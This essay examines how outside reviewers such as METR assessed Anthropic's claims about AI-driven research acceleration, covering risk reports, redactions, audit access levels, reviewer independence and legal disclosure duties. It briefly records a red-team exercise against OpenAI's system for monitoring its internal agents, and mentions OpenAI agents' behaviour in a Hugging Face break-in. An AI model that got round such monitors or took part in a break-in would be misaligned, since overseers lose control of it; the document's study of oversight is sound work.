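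The amount of code a company produces is also a poor guide. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a rise in code output doesn't mean an equal rise in what researchers achieve, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. If coding took half of a researcher's week and became instant while the rest of the work stayed the same, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, however much code they wrote.

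Cotra's model is simple, and its agreement with the polls could be a coincidence, but the model is still useful for checking whether a developer's estimates are consistent. If a developer estimates that AI has doubled the pace of progress but that its researchers get only twice as much done, one of those estimates is probably wrong.

### The August Risk Report and the factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its August Risk Report on the 14th, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. It also reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one. An unreleased model can help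 build its successor, so outsiders who follow only product launches may miss part of any acceleration.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators, the measures that should show a change early, pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this passage and Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, but it thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

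METR also read the private version, where Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from the figures for one of the leading indicators.

At that rate, a company makes about 11 days less than two years of normal progress in a year. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

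An auditor would probably accept the estimate but fault the disclosure. The central figure was reasonable, and Anthropic had a stated reason to think the true value was lower. But the public wording left out the company's own view that the factor might be above 2, which was the most important thing for a reader to know about a threshold at 2. Auditors treat a summary that is more confident than the details behind it as a sign of bias, and Anthropic's account of its February staff survey had the same fault.

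The new definition, with its second baseline, took effect in version 3.4 on 8 July, one week before the end of the period covered. A second verdict, under the April wording, would have shown whether the change affected the result.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% can find it plausible and still lean against it.

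Recalculating a company's figure is the auditor's least ambitious method, but here it was enough to expose the gap between the public wording and the private number. It worked only because METR could see that number. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's report without such access, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was moderately reassured because Anthropic had disclosed many unflattering things it didn't have to. He had doubted the value of periodic Risk Reports and now thinks he was wrong. His praise seems fair, but the report's 186 pages left out the private number, so even a careful reader could not have found it.

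Anthropic later estimated an acceleration factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, and about 1.7 in a card for one of its smaller Haiku models, according to Mowshowitz. A true factor of 1.8 would fit "less than 2", "at least 1.5" and "about 1.7". The statements were therefore consistent, but readers could not tell from them whether the pace was still rising or Anthropic was measuring the same pace with more data.

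### METR's separate estimate

METR had meanwhile begun its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they saw employee surveys. METR took no payment. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as its review of the Risk Report. Anthropic had first redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

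For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) had used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and a few tests of its own, which it ran over ten working days. This evidence shows roughly what one model can do, but to measure the pace of progress, METR needed a dated series of models, including those Anthropic never released. It dated the unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could start using them.

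The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines many benchmarks into one score so that models of different generations can be compared on a single scale. METR found that AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as 29 points a year, read from METR's graph. Dividing by 1.9 puts the old pace at about 15 points a year.

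METR also drew on the redacted evidence for its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wrote that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks because the link between scores on them and wider abilities is uncertain.

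Mowshowitz points out that the data from released models alone could be explained by a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks this explanation no longer works once the unreleased internal models are included. dprkay had an AI model redraw the graph in several ways and reached a conclusion in between, that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the points quite well.

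The difference between these accounts matters for the threshold. A jump counts towards a year's progress, so it could help meet the first condition. But if Anthropic got the jump mostly by training a bigger model, it can't expect another one every year, and the condition about even greater acceleration becomes harder to meet. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

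METR's estimate agrees well with the 1.97 from Anthropic's private report. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR used Anthropic's index, scores and dates. An auditor who builds an independent estimate from the company's own claims records takes the same risk, since errors in the records will make both estimates wrong.

### The chance that the factor is above 2

Anthropic's threshold is at 2, and METR's main figure is 1.9. A rough calculation shows how close this is. Assume that the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, and that 1.9 is the middle value. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is

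(1.030 − 0.405) / 3.92 ≈ 0.159

The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 1.9 is 0.642. The threshold is therefore

(0.693 − 0.642) / 0.159 ≈ 0.32

standard deviations above the middle, and the chance that the factor exceeds it is about 37%, or roughly 0.4. This treats METR's confidence interval as a statement of probability, which is a common shortcut but not strictly what such an interval means.

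On this scale, 1.9 is also closer to the bottom of METR's interval than to the top, and the midpoint is √(1.5 × 2.8) ≈ 2.05. Starting from 2.05 or one of the other estimates changes the answer a great deal. All four rows use the same standard deviation.

| Middle value | Where it comes from | Chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | Midpoint of METR's interval | 56% |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 37% |
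| 1.63 | dprkay's trend after a jump at Mythos | 10% |
| 1.4 | METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1% |

METR got the 1.4 when it included models from other developers in the analysis. As Bot Mutiny explains, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would cast less doubt on the company's own trend. The 1% in the last row is too precise, because that analysis has its own uncertainties.

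The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. When METR varied its analysis choices, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The tests are another problem, because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on more and more of them.

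The measured speedup also depends on when the old trend is taken to end. In April, Anthropic fitted its index with the break at two different models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before the last model in the data, which is a poor basis for a trend, but someone who wanted a particular answer could have chosen the break that favored it.

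Allowing for these omissions widens the range without much changing the chance that the factor exceeds 2. If the 95% interval were 1.1 to 2.9, with 1.9 still in the middle, that chance would be about 42%. The threshold is so close to the centre that extra uncertainty on both sides nearly cancels out. Narrowing the interval around 1.9 would therefore do little to settle whether the factor exceeds 2, but finding out why the other developers' models bring it down to 1.4 might.

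### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up a year later. It guessed that AI's share was about 80% in October 2026, with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that staff now tried far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to build. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

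nostalgebraist gives the best rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. On the public version of the index, the best models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when developers started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak at the time, so Anthropic's could have come from the same improvement in training a year later.

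This fits METR's view that something other than AI helped to start the acceleration. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted without much help from AI, which weakens the objection that the effect of a mere change of method should have worn off by now. METR's reasons for attributing most of today's acceleration to AI are largely redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against this explanation. They have to take the 80% on trust more than any other figure in METR's assessment.

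The share also affects the threshold in a way that is easy to miss. Set the old pace at 1 and the current pace at 1.9. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, other factors account for 0.18, and without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18. Its actual pace is only

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

times that. One of Anthropic's two baselines is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. On a strict reading, that rate is 1.18, and the company would need an overall pace of about 2.4 before it had doubled it.

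Anthropic probably didn't intend this reading. If the baseline already included every other cause, there would be little point in asking separately whether the doubling plausibly comes from automation. But the crossing is at 2.0 under one reading and about 2.4 under the other, and METR's main figure of 1.9 is much further from 2.4. Anthropic could settle which reading applies by adding a sentence to the policy.

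### Three versions of the share-sale filing

On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it amended the filing on 2 and 10 November. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in these filings, so small changes in wording are worth following. Zinner compared the three versions.

In October, Anthropic warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it had happened. On 2 November, it amended the warning to say that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment as adding new AI safety text.

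Eight days later, Anthropic wrote that it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. It removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and kept the admission about late detection.

Anthropic's own admission that it recognised one acceleration late is the most useful result of a retrospective review in this case. A developer that has recognised one acceleration late should expect to recognise the next one late too. Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Such indicators can understate the current pace. If the pace rose steadily from normal to double over a year, the average for that year would be only 1.5 times normal when the true pace reached 2.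 A company that waited for a yearly average of 2 would act far too late, which is a good argument for including the word "expect" in the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and thought it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Still, a customer who read only the card would have concluded that the threshold had not yet been reached. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

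It is hard to establish why Anthropic declared the threshold met in November and not in August. The reason may simply be that it had three more months of data and METR's conclusions. Its incentives had also changed. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the business plan in the original filing was to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Investors who accept that plan would welcome a statement that progress is about to double.

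Declaring the threshold met also has milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would have. Under the current policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. It has no commitment to pause. The November determination fits Karnofsky's argument that milder consequences would help the company be honest about risk, though this is only one case, and the conclusion was in some ways welcome.

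### Reactions and earlier expectations

Cotra reached her own verdict four days before Anthropic did. She works at METR but was speaking for herself, and she had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Based on the public text, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because METR's central judgement was a doubling due mostly to AI, and the policy requires only that such a doubling be plausible.

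She has a good case on a natural reading of the wording, but it is uncertain. A central estimate of "about twice" leaves nearly an even chance that the factor is below 2, and the comparison with the fastest earlier pace depends on which period a reviewer chooses. METR noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic then agreed with her that the threshold was met, but based this on expected progress, whereas she had argued from progress already observed.

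Mowshowitz accepted METR's finding and was mainly surprised that others were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research. He also inferred that the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish was weaker than the rest. This is a reasonable inference, but readers who accept it have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see.

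Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the two people who make the company's threshold determinations. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His summary, as quoted by Brinsa, was that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. His comment predates the 10 November amendment and is more cautious than it.

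Several people outside the company had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised. Greenblatt's range was clearly too low if AI's own contribution is the factor of 1.6 calculated above, but about right if the true overall figure is 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising.

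These forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's help, whereas the experts who predicted the laboratory trial with novices had overestimated it. One possible explanation is that outsiders can't see internal models, which greatly affect the pace of AI research but hardly matter for a trial that uses public models. A reviewer could not correct both groups' forecasts with the same adjustment for optimism.

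Anthropic's determination is now a forecast, and outsiders can't score it. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic could fix this by using its own index. The old pace was about 15 points a year, so a doubled pace would be about 15 points in six months. Anthropic could state the probability that its best internal model will gain at least that much by May 2027, and the date on which it will publish the result. If publishing the probability would reveal too much to competitors, METR could hold it until that date.

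## What reviewers are allowed to see and publish

METR could challenge Anthropic's public wording about acceleration only because it had read the private report. Anthropic then decided how much of the supporting evidence METR could publish. A reviewer that is allowed to see a lot but publish little can reach a sound conclusion that nobody else can check, so the rights to see and to publish evidence both matter.

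### Which checks each kind of access permits

| Access | What a reviewer can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Compare wording over time, score dated forecasts, recalculate published figures | Anything the developer left out |
| The released model | Run independent tests and look for abilities the developer missed | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards hide |
| Written answers | Establish which assumptions the developer stands behind | Whether the answers are true |
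| Private reports and data | Redo the developer's calculations and vary its assumptions | Whether the data are complete |
| Staff interviews | Learn how the developer made its choices and where staff disagree | What staff don't know or dare not say |
| A place inside the company | Follow decisions as people make them and trace figures to their source | Whatever the company can still withhold or cut |

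Written answers often take the form of an assurance checklist, which is a set of statements the reviewer asks the developer to confirm. If the developer claims that a model is below a threshold, the checklist might state that no internal version of the model scored much higher and that the developer has shared every relevant result, including those it won't publish. METR relied on assurances like these when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They help catch oversights, because somebody has to check each statement before confirming it, and if the developer refuses to confirm one, the reviewer knows where to look. They do little to stop a developer that is willing to lie. A reviewer can easily strengthen them by asking for a named signatory and a promise to correct any answer that stops being true.

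With private data, a reviewer has to trace published scores back to their logs to confirm that the tests took place, and compare the full set of logs with the report to find any tests the developer left out. If a developer ran 30 tests and handed over the logs of only 24, the first check would not reveal the omission. The second check requires access to the company's own systems, or at least a complete list of the tests it ran.

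Access of that kind is new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

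In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is harder to achieve than expertise for evaluators inside a company, because nobody outside can rerun their tests.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Miles Brundage works, led the paper. The forecasts of readiness in the table date from January 2026.

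| Level | Length | Typical access | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, some private information, key staff | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to model internals, records of computing use, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
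| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams | Possibly late 2027 |

Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to expose deliberate deception. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They made the later dates conditional on heavy investment starting soon.

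METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration falls between the first two levels. It took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 staff for 11 weeks), and METR interviewed staff and studied private data, as the second level requires. That data included measures of each stage of training and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes. But Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

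Midway through the planned work, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Dropping a check is worse than a redaction in one way, because after a redaction at least one outsider has seen the evidence. Anthropic reports its own figures for how it allocates computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like these. If they do, they could fill the gap.

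### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) also had the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. A reviewer who has both versions can tell the public whether a redacted passage matters without revealing its contents.

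The May 2026 review was weaker in this respect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But a report can withhold most of its evidence without redacting any passages. The Risk Report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including its staff survey, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to keep the rest private.

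Anthropic could have vetoed that review. METR published both its original and updated versions and explained the differences, so readers can see which criticism it dropped after the company promised a correction. Any reviewer whose client sees a draft could adopt this safeguard with little effort.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR got better terms. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. But a company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have disclosed that the company had taken part. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked the findings.

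| Review | Company's control over publication | What METR could disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, Anthropic | Could veto the review | Where its conclusions used private evidence |
| Four-company pilot | No approval of the report; could leave silently or redact its own private information | Removals that METR judged highly relevant |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information | That redactions existed, and whether findings depended on them |
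| Team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No veto; could redact only within narrow categories set in advance | Its opinion of the redactions |

In November, METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR lists the removed material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

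This reason is convincing for details of how Anthropic improved its algorithms, but less so for a broad forecast of the company's pace, which would do little to help a competitor match it. The reason is also convenient, since a company would remove the same pages whether it wanted to slow a dangerous race or protect its lead. METR could describe the redactions, but not in enough detail for readers to judge between these motives.

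Readers can still check METR's reasoning about the benchmark trend, as dprkay did by redrawing the graph. They can also compare the scores of released models with other people's tests, and Anthropic's public statements with its policy. They can't check why METR thought AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or whether anything would soon slow it down. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have read it differently.

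METR could have given two verdicts, one based on public evidence alone and one based on everything it saw. It did something similar in May, when it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the Risk Report. Comparing the two verdicts would show readers how much they are taking on trust. In some cases it would also reveal what the secret evidence showed, so a developer might object.

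The terms for the team inside Anthropic are clearly better as written. According to Сизов, the categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. The assessment published in November began in August, under the broader right to redact. It is unclear whether the narrower categories would have prevented estimates of algorithmic progress from being published, and the team's first published assessment will test this.

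### When Anthropic must accept a review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its AI research threshold. Redactions are significant if they leave readers unable to meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets the redaction condition.

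The first condition is a serious weakness because the duty to bring in a reviewer depends on the conclusion that the reviewer would check. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold, it also avoids the required review. The August Risk Report did not trigger the rule, even though the public version left out how close the company's central estimate was to 2.

The determination of 10 November makes the rule harder to apply because it was based on future models rather than a current one. Read literally, section 3.6 still doesn't require a review, because no model has crossed the threshold. But another part of the same policy lists what the company plans to do once the threshold is met, including Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside party. Anthropic should follow the second passage. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after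 the last one.

The Trust can close the gap by requesting a review of all or part of any Risk Report, a power it has had since version 3.2 of the policy in April 2026, according to Anthropic. That review may be private, however. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and recommended that it do so next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, with Anthropic's cooperation.

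Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests and a reason to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals also can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company.

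Under the compulsory procedure, reviewers receive the private Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They must keep confidential details secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also judge whether the public redactions are justified and whether any are relevant to a disagreement. These are good terms, and it would be better if they applied to every Risk Report.

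Even a compulsory review comes too late to stop a decision, because reviewers get the report after the executives have approved it. They receive it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's two reviews of the August report, which didn't fall under this rule, appeared 67 and 83 days after publication. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

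### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's list of updates shows that outside review has been uneven. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For OpenAI, it published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models. The list includes no separate review of a Google DeepMind model or risk report.

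METR's terms with OpenAI have also varied. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. In 2026 OpenAI let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting the system in use, but METR has not verified this. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in.

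These were useful checks of OpenAI's safeguards and of particular models, but METR's access and reports fell short of a full outside review of a threshold verdict. OpenAI's Critical verdict on Astra needed such a review less than most, since declaring a crossing was expensive for the company. A review would have been more useful for its earlier verdicts that models were below Critical.

Google gave METR access to an internal model as part of the four-company pilot. Readers learned little about Google in particular, because METR let companies anonymize their information and tried to avoid prompting comparisons. Outsiders who want to check Google DeepMind's long series of judgments about its models' cyber capabilities therefore still depend mostly on the company's own model cards and reports.

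### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

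The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern with a reviewer. The public evidence doesn't show what the three disclosed or whether their managers had approved it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets, even with a trusted reviewer. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

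Whoever is right, the dispute weakens interviews as evidence. An employee who has seen colleagues dismissed after contact with an evaluator may give guarded answers, and the evaluator would have no way of knowing. A developer and a reviewer can reduce this problem by agreeing in writing on who may discuss what, and by allowing interviews without managers present. In its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, which helps but doesn't settle what staff may tell a reviewer in private.

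### How independent the reviewers are

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, so it avoids the conflict of interest in financial auditing, where the audited company pays the auditor. It also received about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it does accept free computing. Anthropic supplied the tokens for the November assessment, and METR says it also uses access and tokens from AI companies for research and engineering. METR could publish the value of this help or, with its current funding, pay for some of it.

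METR depends much more on future access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect what companies let it see next time. In the four-company pilot, METR set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these judgements, though any careful reviewer might leave out such a claim.

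Staff also have ties to the companies they review. One member of the team assessing Anthropic had received a job offer from the company and declined it, and METR assigned a colleague without that conflict to check the person's work. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

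Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded from these ties that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also argued that METR was too small for the job and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last objection is the strongest, because the access is still voluntary even though the October terms removed the veto, whereas a bank can't end its examiners' access.

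METR's published work shows that it will criticise a company it depends on. In May, METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. In November, with that access, METR wrote that the August report could have described the acceleration more informatively. The published work doesn't show how much criticism METR has held back. Anthropic also has a reason to tolerate moderate criticism, because readers would give little weight to praise from a reviewer that never objects.

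Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, which could gain business or status from such a system but would also be subject to it.

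### Making secret evidence easier to check

Adding a second reviewer is the most obvious remedy, but it helps less if the company shows both reviewers the same material. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of serious errors. Two fully independent reviewers would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). But if 30% of the errors are in material the company shows no reviewer, reviewers can catch at most 70%, however many there are, and a second reviewer raises the rate only from 60% to about 69%. Anthropic's policy also allows it to give different sections to different specialists, in which case each section may still have only one reviewer.

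Developers could also withhold the evidence at first and later prove that they hadn't altered it. A developer would run the unredacted report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publish the code immediately. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different code. When the developer released the report, say two years later, anyone could run it through the same function and confirm that the codes matched. If the file contains only a number, such as an acceleration factor, the developer must add random characters before making the code, because outsiders could otherwise try every plausible number until one matched.

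The code can't show that the report was accurate or complete, and a developer could refuse to reveal the report. An independent party should therefore hold a copy and release it on a fixed date. The release would come too late to inform decisions about current models, but the prospect of it would give both the developer and the reviewer a reason to be careful. By late 2028, much of what Anthropic removed in November would probably be too old to help a competitor.

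Forecasts are easier to handle because a reviewer can publish a score without revealing the forecasts themselves. METR already had access to Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Suppose a developer gives a reviewer ten forecasts, each a range that it is 80% sure will contain the result. The reviewer can later publish only how many ranges contained the result. If the developer judges its own uncertainty well and the forecasts are independent, five or fewer ranges would be correct only about 3% of the time. Scores for the same model tend to rise and fall together, so the reviewer should spread the forecasts over several models.

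None of these arrangements works if the developer refuses. A regulator or legislature with legal powers could demand the private figures. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress do this for the unredacted METR report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials may lack METR's expertise, and if they keep what they learn secret, the public will still have to rely on someone else's judgement. Officials could hire specialists to read the material and publish their own verdict. The developer could not end that review by withdrawing its consent.

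## Legal duties to forecast, disclose and submit to review

The European Union's rules for advanced AI call for developers to estimate when their models will reach a more dangerous level, but California's and New York's do not. Developers give this estimate to a regulator, and the public may never see it. The two states require developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and can penalise misleading statements. A developer that sells shares to the public is also accountable to its investors.

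| Rules | Forecast of a crossing | Published reasoning | Outside review | Misleading statements | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, to the regulator | Summaries | Usually required, to test the model | Fines for misleading answers to the regulator | Voluntary code; AI Act powers active since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Framework and summaries of assessments | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used any | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
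| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Similar to California | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US securities law | Not required | Facts that matter to investors | For the accounts only | Buyers of the shares can sue | In force |

### The forecast in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

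Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories divide each serious risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and signatories must give their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. The duty covers any model a developer will "have", so it appears to include models kept for internal use.

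A developer must always define at least one tier that its model has not reached, so the duty to forecast continues even after a model reaches the top tier. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity was the highest in its framework when Astra crossed it. On the Code's wording, OpenAI would now need to define a higher tier and estimate when a model will reach it.

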